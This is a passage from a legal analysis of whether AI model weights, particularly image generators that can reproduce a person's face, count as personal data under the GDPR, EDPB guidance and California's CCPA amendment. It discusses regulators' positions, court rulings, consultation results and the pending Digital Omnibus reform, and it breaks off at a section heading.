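Veale, Binns and Edwards set out the opposing view in *Algorithms that Remember* in 2018, before the current chatbots. They drew on two kinds of attack from computer security research. In a model inversion attack, somebody queries a trained model and works backwards to the characteristics of people in the training data. A membership inference attack reveals whether a given person's record was in the training data. In one of the best-known inversion attacks, published in 2015, Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart reconstructed a recognisable picture of a person's face using the person's name and access to a face-recognition model trained on that person, although the model was built only to classify faces.

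Veale, Binns and Edwards inferred that training does not irreversibly transform personal data, and that the law could therefore class some models as personal data. They explored which rights would follow if it did. The nearest existing category is pseudonymised data, meaning records in which a code replaces each person's name. Such records remain personal data for anyone who can undo the replacement. The HmbBfDI set aside membership inference and model inversion attacks in a footnote, on the view that they show how probable it is that certain data were used in training, but not that the model contains them. That may be a fair reply to membership inference, but it is harder to accept for a model inversion attack that produces a picture of somebody's face.

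The most direct answer to Hamburg came from three researchers at the University of Tübingen. Nolte, Finck and Meding (2025), in *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models*, argued that if somebody can extract personal data from a model by reasonably likely means, the model itself is personal data. They began with the evidence that language models memorise, citing estimates that a model can retain between 0.1 and 10 percent of its training data word for word. Then they took up the objections:

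- The format does not matter. A JPEG picture or an MP3 recording is personal data although nobody can see a face or hear a voice in the raw file.
- That nobody can locate a person's data among the parameters does not prove that the data are absent.
- A model differs from a statistical report because a user can put a name to it and get information about that individual.
- Information need not be accurate to be personal data. A blurred picture may be enough to identify somebody.

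They also ran an experiment on GPT-J 6B, a small open language model. The model completed "The last name of the president of the USA is" with "Trump". After the researchers edited this fact in the weights, the model answered "Macron", while its answer to an unrelated question about the Eiffel Tower stayed the same. They concluded that the weights store personal data that can be edited. But when they asked about the American president in a different way, the edited model still answered "Trump". The fact was stored in the weights in more than one place or form, so the experiment supports their claim about storage but also shows how hard it would be to edit the data completely.

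Hamburg's data protection authority, the HmbBfDI, had cited an experiment by researchers at the AI company Anthropic. They found the internal pattern that corresponds to the Golden Gate Bridge in one of their models and strengthened it, after which the chatbot kept steering every conversation to the bridge. The HmbBfDI took this as an illustration that one cannot adjust a model selectively without risking its overall function. But the researchers could strengthen the pattern only because the model had one for that particular bridge, which fits poorly with the idea that training leaves only general regularities behind.

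If a model is personal data, every operation on it counts as processing. Nolte and colleagues listed training, storing, uploading, downloading, fine-tuning and sharing, each of which would need a legal basis. A university researcher who puts a model on a public site could become a controller, with duties towards everyone whose data the model has memorised. The most serious breaches carry fines of up to 20 million euros or, for companies, 4 percent of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. The researchers admitted that access and erasure would be very hard to carry out, but held that this difficulty does not put models outside the law. They suspected that the authorities who disagreed had reasoned backwards from consequences those authorities found unworkable.

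Nolte and colleagues may have overstated how isolated the other side is, however. The EDPB's 2024 opinion holds only that models trained on personal data cannot be presumed anonymous in all cases, and it calls for case-by-case examination. They read it as implying that most such models are themselves personal data. They also allowed that some providers might not have to remove anything from the weights if they filter what users see. This puts their position closer to Bitkom's in practice than their legal conclusion suggests.

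### What became of the Hamburg position

Pesch, a law professor at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, reported that Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) had expressly abandoned its view at a hearing before the Higher Regional Court of Cologne. Pesch attributed this to two independent sources in a footnote to *Stellungnahme zur Konsultation der BfDI zum datenschutzkonformen Umgang mit personenbezogenen Daten*, a 2025 submission to the federal commissioner. The court case, decided on 23 May 2025, concerned Meta's plan to train AI on public Facebook and Instagram posts.

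The authority's account of the hearing does not mention this. HmbBfDI's *34. Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz* (2026), its annual report for 2025, records that the authority explained to the court when a company may train on personal data, and that the court did not accept its doubts about older posts. But the report also describes the 2024 theses as an impulse for debate that has now been replaced by the EDPB opinion, which the authority helped draft. Pesch's report of the hearing is hearsay, but it fits the written record, and the 2024 paper should no longer be cited as the Hamburg authority's current position.

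The authority did not adopt the opposing view either. In its report, it still compares the model to an engine and the system to the vehicle built around it, and maintains that the risks to people arise mainly when a system processes data, not from the mere existence of a model. But it ends the chapter on the Cologne case by complaining that the data of millions of users have flowed irrevocably into Meta's model. It is hard to see why this would be irrevocable if the model contained no personal data.

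Hamburg's practice has changed less than its legal reasoning. In October 2025 the HmbBfDI finished examining LLMoin, a language-model system for the city's administration, using the European opinion as its standard. It checked whether filters and standing instructions to the model kept the risk of extraction low enough, and found them sufficient for a system with a limited circle of internal users. The operators handle objections and requests for correction or erasure with a list of blocked terms and a step that identifies the intent behind a prompt. The 2024 paper had already recommended measures at the system level, but they now serve to reduce a risk arising from the model itself, which the authority used to say held no personal data.

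### The German consultation

Germany's federal data protection commissioner (BfDI) consulted the public on the question in the summer of 2025. BfDI's *Consultation on the data protection-compliant handling of personal data in AI models* (2025) dealt with language models and defined memorisation more broadly than computer scientists usually do. Its definition included reproductions of a training text's meaning, as well as exact copies, where they help to identify a person. Applied to images, this definition would probably cover a learned identity as well as a memorised photograph.

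Two members of the commissioner's staff presented the results in January 2026. *Personenbezug in großen Sprachmodellen* (Bortnikov and Gosten, 2026) reports that the office evaluated 30 replies, more than half of them from business. One sixth of respondents held that a language model is never anonymous, one sixth that it always is, and two thirds wanted to weigh the risk in each case. The presenters noted that the "always anonymous" position contradicts the European opinion. Of the respondents, 37 percent called the danger of extraction real or high and 27 percent called it low. The rest thought that it varied, that safeguards reduced it, or that nothing extracted was personal data.

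Respondents agreed more on remedies, with 76 percent of the answers favouring meeting people's requests at the level of the system, through filters and further training that teaches the model to hold information back. Only 4 percent thought that unlearning, the removal of data from a trained model, was applicable. Bortnikov and Gosten summarised the system-level approach as treating the symptoms, but also as the only practical one at present. One anonymous respondent said that a developer could remove every official image of Mickey Mouse and the concept would probably survive through copies and references to him.

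Thirty self-selected replies cannot settle a legal question, and the commissioner had stated in advance that the consultation would not prejudge anything. Some replies also rested more on principle than on evidence. D64's *Konsultation zum datenschutzkonformen Umgang mit personenbezogenen Daten in KI-Modellen* (2025), from a German association for digital policy, pointed out that strict anonymisation could deprive language models of their central ability to represent and connect knowledge about the real world. BfDI's *34. Tätigkeitsbericht für den Datenschutz und die Informationsfreiheit* (2026) records that the findings went into a guide on the use of AI in federal authorities. The guide covers data memorised in language models, according to heise online's *Federal Data Protection Commissioner publishes guide for AI and data protection*.

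### Whether the answer depends on who holds the model

An intermediate view is that the same model can be personal data for one holder and not for another. The number on the library card is personal data for the librarian, who can look it up, but perhaps not for a stranger who finds the card in the street. The same could be true of weights. The company that trained the violinist's generator has her photographs and captions to compare with the output. A furniture maker that uses a copy only to place sofas in empty rooms, through a menu with no free text, has no practical way to get her face out of it.

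Several participants in the German debate argued along these lines without settling the theory. Bitkom wanted a lower threshold for anonymity where only authorised staff can use a model under strict controls. Pesch considers large pre-trained language models to be personal data but stressed how much the risk depends on the use. A feature that transcribes voice messages is far less likely to reveal somebody's personal data from the training set than a public chatbot, which may do so in response to a prompt as simple as "Who is" and a name. If a company only uses such a model for a fixed task, Pesch would look at the risks of that task, not at everything researchers have ever extracted from the model.

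This view explains why a regulator might leave the furniture maker alone and still act against the developer. One difficulty is that a file's legal status would change whenever somebody copied it to another server. The view also offers little protection to companies that publish their weights. Anyone can download them, remove the safeguards and type in names, and the GDPR counts means of identification that either the holder or another person is reasonably likely to use. Many people could identify someone from an image generator's output, because nobody needs the training set to recognise an acquaintance.

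### What changes when the output is a face

The Hamburg paper dealt only with text, but its premise about fragments has a counterpart in image generators. An image generator draws on numerous small regularities about skin, light and the shape of noses, each learned from many people's pictures. None of these relates to the violinist any more than the fragment "ller" relates to Mia Müller.

"Mü" and "ller" go together because thousands of families are called Müller, but the violinist's particular combination of features goes with her name only because she looks like that. In the experiment with invented names described earlier, models drew the real Jodie Foster when given her name and a stranger whose face varied when given "Jolie Fuster". This separates knowledge of a particular person from knowledge of general patterns quite clearly. So the claim that training leaves only general patterns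 is weaker for a learned face than for a surname.

A face also identifies people more directly than most text does. The sentence "Mia Müller has lied" could be about any woman with that name, and a reader needs further details to know which. A good likeness of the violinist shows anyone who knows her which woman it is, even without a name. Somebody still has to recognise the face or have a photograph for comparison, but friends, colleagues and face-recognition services can do this easily and without breaking into anything.

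That undermines Hamburg's point about verification. As the HmbBfDI argued, one may need the training data to tell whether a chatbot has memorised a claim about somebody or made it up. But any reasonably clear photograph of the violinist is enough to check whether a generated face is hers, and people who know her well can do it from memory. Chance resemblance remains possible, but repeating the request usually exposes it, and that takes no special skill. The user doesn't have to mount an attack either. Extracting training pictures from Stable Diffusion took a large search, but afterwards anybody could call up the portrait of Ann Graham Lotz by typing her name.

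In other respects, moving from text to images helps the sceptics. For most people, nobody has been able to retrieve anything from an image model that came from their photographs, since copies are rare and a model usually needs a few hundred pictures to learn a face. A likeness also conveys little beyond appearance, while a chatbot can produce claims about a person's job, illnesses and alleged crimes. Calling an image model personal data about everyone in its training set would therefore be an overstatement. The claim is stronger for people whose likeness the model can reproduce, so the question for the violinist is whether she is one of them.

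### The compressed file and the painter

Two comparisons recur in this argument, and they support opposite conclusions. The first is between a model and a compressed file. The American scholars Cooper and Grimmelmann compared training to making a ZIP file, because it shrinks data while keeping the essentials, and Nolte and colleagues adopted the comparison. A JPEG is a better match for image models, because JPEG compression discards detail. A JPEG of the violinist consists of numbers that describe patterns of light and dark in small blocks of the picture. None of these numbers looks like her, yet nobody doubts that the file is personal data.

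The comparison fits a memorised photograph closely. The copy of the Lotz portrait differed from the original by not much more than ordinary JPEG compression would cause. The HmbBfDI had rejected a related comparison, with encryption, because no key restores all of a model's training data. That is true, but a model can store some personal data without storing all of its training data. A photo archive that loses most of its pictures in a fire still holds personal data about the people in the remaining pictures.

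The JPEG comparison fits a learned identity less well, since the model cannot restore any particular photograph. A JPEG also holds one picture, and its owner can delete it without affecting any other, whereas the same weights produce every face the model draws. A face-recognition template is a closer match in one respect, because a system may calculate it from several photographs and it may be useless for restoring any of them. Under the GDPR, the template still counts as information about the person, so losing the original photographs does not by itself make the remaining data anonymous. But unlike a learned identity, a template has its own record, which can be found and erased.

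The other comparison is with a painter who has seen the violinist play and can paint her from memory. Nobody would say that the painter's head stores personal data in the legal sense, or that the violinist could demand its erasure, which suggests treating a generator that has merely learned to draw her the same way. Part of the reason to treat it differently is that the GDPR covers automated processing and organised files, and human memory is neither. There are also practical differences. The painter cannot be copied onto ten thousand computers, and she may decline a commission that would humiliate the violinist. A company owns its model's weights, sells access to them and can change them without interfering with anyone's mind. The painter's sketchbook is a closer equivalent to the weights. Labelled paper sketches of the violinist, filed under her name, may well be personal data.

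The comparison still helps distinguish likenesses that come from general skill. A painter who has never seen the violinist but works from a detailed description or a photograph relies on such skill. This corresponds to a generator working from a reference image.

### Two copyright rulings

Courts have dealt with a similar question in copyright law, and two judgments from November 2025 seem to contradict each other. In GEMA v OpenAI, a German music rights society sued over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, which OpenAI's models had reproduced in response to simple prompts. OpenAI argued that its models do not store particular training texts but reflect what they have learned from the training data as a whole. The Hamburg authority had made a similar argument the year before. The Munich Regional Court rejected OpenAI's argument on 11 November. It held that the lyrics were fixed in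 the models' parameters and that this was a reproduction under copyright law, even though the parameters hold only probabilities. The judgment was open to appeal.

A week earlier, on 4 November, the English High Court decided Getty Images v Stability AI, which concerned Stable Diffusion. Getty, a picture agency, had dropped its claim about the training itself during the trial because it lacked evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. It still argued that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability AI had brought into the country. The judge accepted that an intangible thing such as a model could in principle be an infringing copy, but held that this one was not, because its weights did not store or reproduce Getty's works. In December 2025 the judge gave Getty permission to appeal on the point.

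The rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the courts had different facts before them. GEMA had shown that the models returned specific lyrics. Getty argued that the model was an infringing copy because making it in Britain would have infringed copyright, not that the weights contained copies of its photographs. The English court therefore did not find that image models never memorise, and the extraction experiments on Stable Diffusion show that they sometimes do.

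The Munich ruling helps the argument that a model stores a memorised photograph of the violinist. The court accepted that parameters can contain a particular text even though nobody can read it there, and that reasoning extends easily to a particular portrait. But the ruling does not bind anyone applying the GDPR, and a copyright claim would usually belong to the photographer, not to her.

The parallel between copyright and data protection ends when a model has learned a person's identity. Copyright protects a particular work, so a court has to find that work, or a recognisable part of it, in the model or its output. A new picture of the violinist on a beach may not copy any photograph, in which case a copyright claim over the photographs would probably fail. The GDPR does not require a copied work, and her appearance is information about her whichever photographs the model learned it from.

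## Applying the European test to a likeness

EU regulators' working answer to this dispute is in two documents. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024* (2024) sets the standard a model must meet to count as anonymous. The draft guidelines on anonymisation, which the EDPB opened to consultation in July 2026, give a method for checking whether a conclusion about somebody depends on that person's records. Neither document deals with image generators specifically, so applying them to a face takes some interpretation.

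### The standard for an anonymous model

In September 2024 the Irish data protection authority asked the EDPB whether a finished model trained on personal data always falls outside the definition of personal data. The EDPB answered in December with the case-by-case approach described earlier. National authorities should take "utmost account" of the opinion when they investigate a company.

An authority looks first at what the developer designed the model to do. Under paragraph 29, a model designed to supply personal data about people in its training data cannot be anonymous, so the authority needs no further test. The two examples are the voice-mimicking model mentioned earlier and any model designed to reply with personal data from its training when a user asks about a specific person.

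That second example could cover some general image generators. Z-Image's developers, for instance, used captions that name public figures, and the obvious benefit is that a user can type such a name and get the right face. A regulator could say the model was therefore designed to supply data about named people. The developers would reply that the product is meant to illustrate anything, and that the EDPB meant models "specifically designed" to reveal personal data. That reply is reasonable for most generators, but it would be hard to make for a company that advertised how faithfully its product draws celebrities.

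For every other model, two likelihoods matter. One is that somebody could extract personal data from the weights directly, with little or no use of the prompt. The other is that somebody could obtain the data by querying the model, on purpose or by accident. Call these e(i) and q(i) for a person i whose data the developer used in training. The model is anonymous only if

e(i) and q(i) are both insignificant for every person i,

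taking into account all the means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. The EDPB gives no figure for "insignificant".

The test is strict because it must hold for every person, so a low average q(i) is not enough. Stable Diffusion rarely copied its training images, but prompting it with only the name "Ann Graham Lotz" reproduced her portrait, so q(i) for her was far from insignificant.

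The EDPB also counts inaccurate output, so the test covers a picture that gets the violinist's nose slightly wrong. The picture need not exist yet, because the test concerns what people could obtain. *Beyond Disclosure* (KC, Neekhra and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that memorisation is already processing that needs a legal justification, and that the harm grows as the information becomes easier to obtain. The paper is mainly about text, but the same reasoning applies to a stored portrait.

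Paragraph 44 adds that an authority should consider direct access to the model. This limits what a company can achieve with an output filter, a check outside the weights that blocks requests for a person. Blocking the violinist's name lowers q(i) for people who use the company's website but doesn't change e(i), because anyone with the weights file can run the model without the filter. An authority may therefore judge a publicly downloadable model more severely than one only a company's employees can access, and expect the public model's developer to test it against more kinds of attack.

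The company has to supply the evidence. The EDPB lists documents that an authority should ideally see, including test reports, the results of simulated attacks, and the ratio of training data to parameters. Stable Diffusion's two bytes of weights per picture would be relevant, although such a ratio cannot rule out a copy of one particular portrait. Passing a test against a known attack shows only that the model resists that attack. If the authority cannot confirm from the documents that the company made the model anonymous, it can find that the company has breached its duty under Article 5 to demonstrate compliance. The violinist therefore does not have to prove what is in the weights, although one proposal described earlier would require that.

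### When weights relate to a person

The draft guidelines analyse the definition of personal data in more detail. The consultation closed on 30 October 2026 and the final version will follow, according to Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation*. The law firm expects the final version to keep most of the draft text, as has usually happened with earlier guidelines.

Information can relate to a person through its content, its purpose or its effect, and any one is enough. A medical record relates to the patient by content. The value of a house relates to the owner by purpose when a tax office uses it to calculate the owner's tax. The EDPB illustrates effect with taxi location data, which a firm collects to plan better routes but which also shows when each driver takes a break.

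What a generator has learned about the violinist's appearance relates to her by content, even if the link is not visible in the raw numbers. Paragraph 17 covers information whose connection to a person appears only after further processing, including aggregate data that seem to describe only groups. The EDPB asks what a technique could extract from the whole model, so the Hamburg authority's former argument that a model's parts reflect general patterns does not settle the question.

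If a company insists that its weights are only about faces in general, their effect is a useful second way to show that they relate to a particular person. Like the taxi firm, the company collected the data for another purpose, but its product lets any user put a named woman into a degrading scene. This can harm her in a way that does not affect women the model cannot draw.

### Whose means of identification count

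The second part of the definition, whether the person is identifiable, can depend on who holds the data. The leading case is EDPS v SRB, which the Court of Justice decided in September 2025. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors who might be owed compensation. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025), the SRB replaced the direct identifiers with a code for each comment and passed the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, but kept the key that linked the codes to the people. Some of the shareholders and creditors complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, that nobody had told them about Deloitte.

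The Court held that coded data are not automatically personal data for whoever receives them. According to *EU Court Clarifies When Pseudonymised Data Is Not Personal Data* (Werry, Éles and colleagues, 2025), that depends on whether the recipient can reasonably re-identify the individuals, given the technical, organisational and legal circumstances. The SRB still lost on the duty to inform. It could identify the people when it collected their comments, so it had to tell them who would receive the data, regardless of whether Deloitte could identify them.

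The EDPB builds its draft on this ruling but closes several possible loopholes. When a firm processes data on another party's behalf, whether the data are personal is judged from that party's perspective, so a cloud provider that hosts the weights for the generator company cannot rely on not knowing who the violinist is. If a holder is likely to pass the data to someone who can identify the people in them, the data are personal for the holder too. A contract that forbids identification does not count as a legal prohibition, and the EDPB warns against relying on a holder's lack of motive to identify anyone. The means of identification that may matter include those available to friends, colleagues, journalists, rogue employees and criminals.

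Under these rules, the violinist is almost certainly identifiable if the generator has a text box, because any user can type her name and her friends can recognise the result. A developer that releases the weights gives them to people who can identify her, so it can hardly argue that it is unable to do so itself.

### The comparison with and without one person's records

In its draft, the EDPB proposes three criteria for anonymous data: no record stands out as one individual's, the data cannot be linked to the same individual elsewhere, and nothing revealing can be inferred about an individual. The first two suit tables and other data with separate records. A model's weights have no separate records, and the EDPB mentions AI models under the third criterion, No Inference.

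An inference violates this criterion if it is specific and meaningful. It is specific if it concerns a single identified or identifiable person. To be meaningful, it must be liable to affect that person's rights and interests, rely on the data under examination, and not be available from general knowledge or from data about the population at large.

The last two conditions guard against a mistake that the draft describes, which is to treat information as personal data because personal data can be inferred from it. One can infer personal data from almost anything. From "Green is a popular colour" one might guess that Connor likes green. The guess is personal data about Connor, but the sentence about green is not. Similarly, a bank may learn from anonymous loan records that people with certain characteristics often fail to repay, and apply this to a new customer who was never in the records.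 The prediction is about the customer and may lead the bank to refuse them a loan, but the records contain nothing about them.

A model that has learned what forty-year-old women from Lyon tend to look like may generate a face that resembles the violinist's. That resemblance alone does not show that the weights hold data about her.

To separate the two situations, one should ideally trace how the inference came about. Nobody can yet do this reliably for a large image model, so the second method in the draft matters more. It compares two versions of the data, one made with the person's records and one without them. A footnote in the draft sets this out in symbols, and they translate to an image model as follows:

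- D is the training set, and A is the training process, so A(D) is the finished model.
- D′ is the same training set without any data relating to the violinist, so A(D′) is the comparison model.
- S is the statement to be inferred, here "the violinist looks like this".
- z is any additional information that the user brings, such as a prompt.

If S follows from A(D) and z but not from A(D′) and z, the inference relies on her records, and the weights relate to her. If it works equally well with both models, it comes from other people's data. In probabilities, her records matter if

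P(S | A(D), z) is clearly greater than P(S | A(D′), z),

where P(S | A(D), z) is the probability of getting her face from the finished model with the prompt z. Suppose that the violinist's name produces her face in 80 of 100 attempts with the finished model and in none with the comparison model. Her records are then the only explanation. If both models produce a face like hers in two of 100 attempts, the finished model knows no more about her than about any other woman.

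When the criterion is violated, the EDPB also wants a check of whether the inference lets somebody single the person out. With a good likeness this check is usually short, because a recognisable face distinguishes a person from others.

### Verdicts on the five routes

The comparison gives a different result for each of the five ways in which a model can come to depict somebody.

| Route | Model trained with the person's records, A(D) | Model trained without them, A(D′) | Are the weights personal data about this person? |
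|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised photograph | Returns the photograph | Returns some other picture | Yes, if somebody could realistically obtain the copy |
| Learned identity | Draws the person in new scenes | Draws a stranger | Yes, for anyone able to prompt for the person |
| Fine-tuned model | Draws the person | Draws a stranger | Yes, by design |
| Reference image | Draws the person from the upload | Does the same | No, but the upload and the output are |
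| Chance or description | Occasionally draws a similar face | Does so about as often | No, though the output may be |

Under the European test, whether a memorised photograph counts as stored personal data depends on the effort needed to extract it. Extraction can take less effort than the search that uncovered the copies in Stable Diffusion, which a sceptic could call disproportionate. A company that keeps its training captions can start with the most duplicated pictures, and once one person has found a working prompt, anyone can use it. The EDPB also considers that most documented extraction techniques need only limited resources, and that AI agents will reduce the resources needed further.

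A learned identity meets the conditions just as clearly, although the model stores no photograph. The inference concerns one woman, would not exist without her records, and can affect her because people can use it to make pictures of her without her consent. Those pictures are new, but the EDPB does not require the inferred information to appear word for word or pixel for pixel in the original data. The opinion also supports this conclusion, because it is enough that an output relates to someone whose data the developer used in training.

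The design rule in paragraph 29 already settles the question for fine-tuned models. They are also a rare case in which no comparison model has to be built, because the original model serves as one. If the original model draws a stranger when given the violinist's name and the fine-tuned version draws her, the added training caused the difference. If the result of that training is stored in a separate LoRA file, the file is personal data about her and the original model's status does not change.

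When a user uploads a reference photograph, it is part of z. Both models receive it and both can place her on the beach, so the weights contribute only a general skill. The weights do hold something about her if the finished model correctly adds details that the upload did not show and the comparison model does not. For example, the finished model might correctly fill in the missing half of her portrait while the comparison model invents a plausible substitute.

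A chance resemblance is like the case of Connor and the colour green. So is a likeness produced from a detailed description, as long as the words themselves narrow down the face. A phrase that stands in for a name, such as "the 44th president of the United States", is different, because it would no longer produce Barack Obama's face if the developer left his pictures out of the training data. Building D′ therefore means removing every picture of the person, including those with no name in the caption.

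### An actor and a schoolteacher

If a film actor's name appears in the captions of 8,000 training pictures, far more than the few hundred that Verma and colleagues found necessary, typing his name will almost certainly produce his face. Unless the developer specifically designed the generator to depict him, an authority would move on to the two likelihoods. The second, q(i), is high, and he does not need to show that anybody has misused the model. Without his records the model would draw a stranger, so the inference relies on them and the weights are personal data about him.

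The company's best objection is that the actor's appearance is widely known, and an inference is not meaningful if it could come from general knowledge. But on that reading, the weights would be personal data about little-known people and anonymous for famous ones, an odd result under a law that does not exempt public information about people. The draft's reasoning also points against this reading. The EDPB uses "general knowledge" for conclusions that come from generalising over many people and are no longer connected to individuals, and the actor's face could not be worked out by generalising from other men's faces. Still, the draft does not discuss facts about famous individuals, and it would help if the final version did.

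The model could still count as storing his personal data if the company blocked his name. A good filter would protect him from most users of the website, but the company would still hold weights that produce his face once an engineer switches the filter off. The EDPB counts the means available to the controller as well as those available to everyone else.

A schoolteacher might have three pictures in the same training set. One is on her school's staff page with her name, one shows a running club's relay team with four names in the caption, and one is an unlabelled picture from a friend's wedding. Three pictures are about one per cent of the lowest estimate of how many a model needs to learn a face. Prompting the model with her name will probably produce a different woman each time, as it would if the model had been trained without her pictures. If so, the weights are not personal data about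 her. Her rights still cover the three photographs and any output that happens to show her.

This could change if the school used her portrait on a hundred pages and the model memorised it because of the duplication, or if the picture is very unusual, like the three outliers that Imagen copied. The company can check both by prompting with her name and with the captions it has on file. If a generator draws her from her name alone and neither explanation fits, somebody may have fine-tuned it on her photographs, or the company may have missed pictures labelled with another spelling of her name or a maiden name.

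A weaker inference is that the teacher's picture was in the training set. In the EDPB's example, attributes in a supposedly anonymous dataset show that Alex belongs to a rowing club. If the training pictures came from the open web, the inference reveals little more than that hers was online. If they were photographs of a skin clinic's patients, it would reveal that she had been a patient, and the weights could be personal data about her even if the model never produced her face.

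### Where the test is hard to apply

Outside fine-tuning, the comparison model almost never exists. Even if a company trained one, two runs on identical data produce different weights, because the order of the pictures and the noise are random. The test would have to compare how often each model produces the face, and the draft gives no figure for how large a difference counts. If tracing and comparison are both impossible, the EDPB lets a company rely on a rebuttable presumption by showing that the inference could have come from general knowledge. That works for the relay runner who resembles a generated stranger. It is hard to see how it could work for a face that appears only under one name. Testing practice includes cheaper substitutes for the comparison.

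Mathematics offers a partial way round the missing model. Differential privacy, one of the protective techniques that the EDPB recommends authorities look for, limits how much any one record can influence training, usually by capping its effect on each adjustment and adding random noise. In its simplest form it guarantees that, for every set O of possible results,

P(A(D) is in O) ≤ e^ε × P(A(D′) is in O),

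where D and D′ differ by one record and a smaller ε means a stricter guarantee. This is close to the comparison in the draft guidelines, except that the developer proves the limit in advance and need not train the second model. The guarantee weakens with the number of records, because for k records the factor becomes e^(kε). With a strict ε of 0.1 per photograph, the teacher's three pictures can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^0.3, or about 1.35. For the actor's 8,000 pictures the limit is e^800, which is no limit at all. A developer could thus prove that the weights reveal next to nothing about the teacher and still have no defence against the actor. The noise also makes the pictures worse.

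A single identifiable person may bring the whole model under the GDPR. The EDPB considers a dataset anonymous only if the protection works for everyone in it, and an attack can count as successful even if it works against only one person. A holder of mixed personal and anonymous data has to treat all of it as containing personal data unless it handles the parts separately. Sidley stresses, however, that some personal records do not automatically make an entire dataset personal. Both statements can hold for a table, because the holder can remove the personal rows. A company generally cannot isolate the weights that encode the actor's likeness, so the GDPR covers the whole file.

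On this reading, hardly any general image model that can draw celebrities is anonymous. The effect on individuals is limited, because a file can contain personal data about the actor without containing any about the teacher, and his claim to have the weights changed does not give her one. The effect on the company is considerable, because it needs a legal basis for keeping a file that contains anyone's personal data.

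Under the draft, an attack that succeeds only once does not always count as identification. If somebody infers the salaries of all employees in a large organisation but gets only one right, and cannot tell which, the technique does not identify anybody. A generator that occasionally produced a real person's face among thousands of invented ones would resemble this case if nobody could tell the real face from the others. This defence is weaker for faces than for salaries, because the person's friends could recognise the real face.

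Judging anonymity separately for each holder also gives companies less room to claim anonymity than it might seem. The furniture maker from the previous section offers its customers only a menu for placing sofas. But if the weights sit on its own server, an employee can bypass the menu and type a name, so the company's lack of interest in violinists does not make the model anonymous. The company has a stronger case if the developer hosts the model and sends it only finished pictures, because it then has no access to the weights. A copy's status can also change. If a stolen copy appears on a public site or someone finds a new extraction method, the EDPB expects the holder to reassess, and anonymous data can become personal again.

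### The proposal to change the definition

This analysis depends on the current wording of Article 4(1), which the European Commission proposed to amend on 19 November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus. According to White, the amendment would have established that data are not necessarily personal just because somebody could use them to identify an individual. The Commission's stated aim, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, was to reform the treatment of pseudonymised data.

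The EDPB and the EDPS opposed the change in a joint opinion, adopted on 10 February 2026 according to Cuatrecasas' *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal* (2026). The Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, warned that the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data". Ten days after the opinion, a draft that dropped the new definition circulated among the member states' governments. The D9+ business federations (2026), which represent companies in eleven countries, called dropping it "not a good idea".

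The Council of the EU's *Explanatory note accompanying the Presidency compromise text* (2026), from April, records that a majority of governments wanted to leave Article 4(1) unchanged. It proposes a separate Article 29a, which would move the test of means reasonably likely to be used from the recitals into the body of the regulation. The EDPB would also have to issue an opinion on when pseudonymisation prevents anyone but the controller from identifying people. In June the Council of the EU (2026) added a paragraph about passing on pseudonymised data. By September, according to Tar (2026) in *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise*, the compromise text stated that pseudonymised data are not personal data for an organisation that cannot identify the individual.

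The governments announced their final negotiating position on 21 October in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Four days later, the European Parliament had not yet agreed on its own, according to Rijo's *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026). Two parliamentary committees share responsibility for the proposal, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*, and noyb's *Ranking* covers more than 1,000 amendments by members of the Parliament to the privacy provisions alone. Negotiations between the institutions can start only when the Parliament has a position, so the Commission's version could still return.

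Neither version would do much for the company whose model drew the violinist. It holds the weights, runs the prompt box and has her photographs, so it can identify her by its own means. The Commission's amendment would mainly have benefited holders such as the furniture maker. Article 29a is less certain to help them, because it concerns pseudonymised data, in which a code replaces a name and somebody keeps the key separately. An image model has no separate key, and any user can type the name that leads to the violinist's face.

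## Rules and decisions outside the European Union

California's legislature amended its definition of personal data to mention AI systems explicitly, whereas European regulators have had to apply a definition written before image generators existed. Canada's privacy commissioner has decided a case about a generator that depicted real people, although the decision depended more on the pictures than on the model.

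### California's amendment of 2024

The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) gives the state's residents rights against larger companies that handle their personal information, meaning information that identifies, relates to or could reasonably be linked with a particular person or household. Governor Gavin Newsom signed an amendment, Assembly Bill 1008, on 28 September 2024, and it took effect on 1 January 2025, according to EPIC's *California legislative session roundup*. Under the amendment, personal information can exist in "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information", as quoted by Francis, Do and Gray in *Do LLMs Contain Personal Information?*.

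California's amendment settles only part of the question that divides Europe. It lists AI systems among the places where personal information can exist, along with paper documents and video tapes. But most models may hold no information about a particular person, just as most sheets of paper don't, so somebody still has to show that a given model does.

Taken alone, the Californian phrase "capable of outputting" would cover too much. Any generator that accepts a reference image can output a picture of the person in it, even if its weights hold nothing about that person. The EDPB's comparison of a model with and without someone's records excludes such cases. The Californian wording includes no such comparison, though a court could reach the same result by asking whether the information was in the system before the user typed or uploaded anything.

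An earlier version of the bill listed "the model weights of artificial neural networks" beside compressed and encrypted files, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The final text refers to systems instead, which could matter if a company blocks a person's name but its model's weights can still produce her face. The company could argue that the product as a whole, including the filter, is no longer capable of outputting her face. She could reply that filters fail, that an engineer can switch this one off, and that the statute's list of formats only gives examples, so weights may count even though the final text does not name them.

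Business groups asked Newsom to veto the bill. In CCIA's *CA AB 1008 Veto Request Coalition* (2024), a letter published by a technology trade association, they called the reference to AI systems "inaccurate and misleading" and predicted confusion about companies' duties. They objected to treating an AI system as a format for storing information, much as Bitkom argues that a model is not a database. But the bill's list of formats also includes compressed files, which hold information in a form people cannot read directly.

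Lawyers also disagreed about whether the amendment changed the law. Mahoney (2024), in *Legislative Update and Possible Authorization for CPPA's Positions on Pending Legislation*, advised the board of the California Privacy Protection Agency that the bill underscored existing law. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, in *California legislature clarifies privacy obligations for AI models* (2024), expected it to add obligations. If Mahoney is right, a model could already contain personal information under California law before 2025.

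### Public photographs and the right to delete

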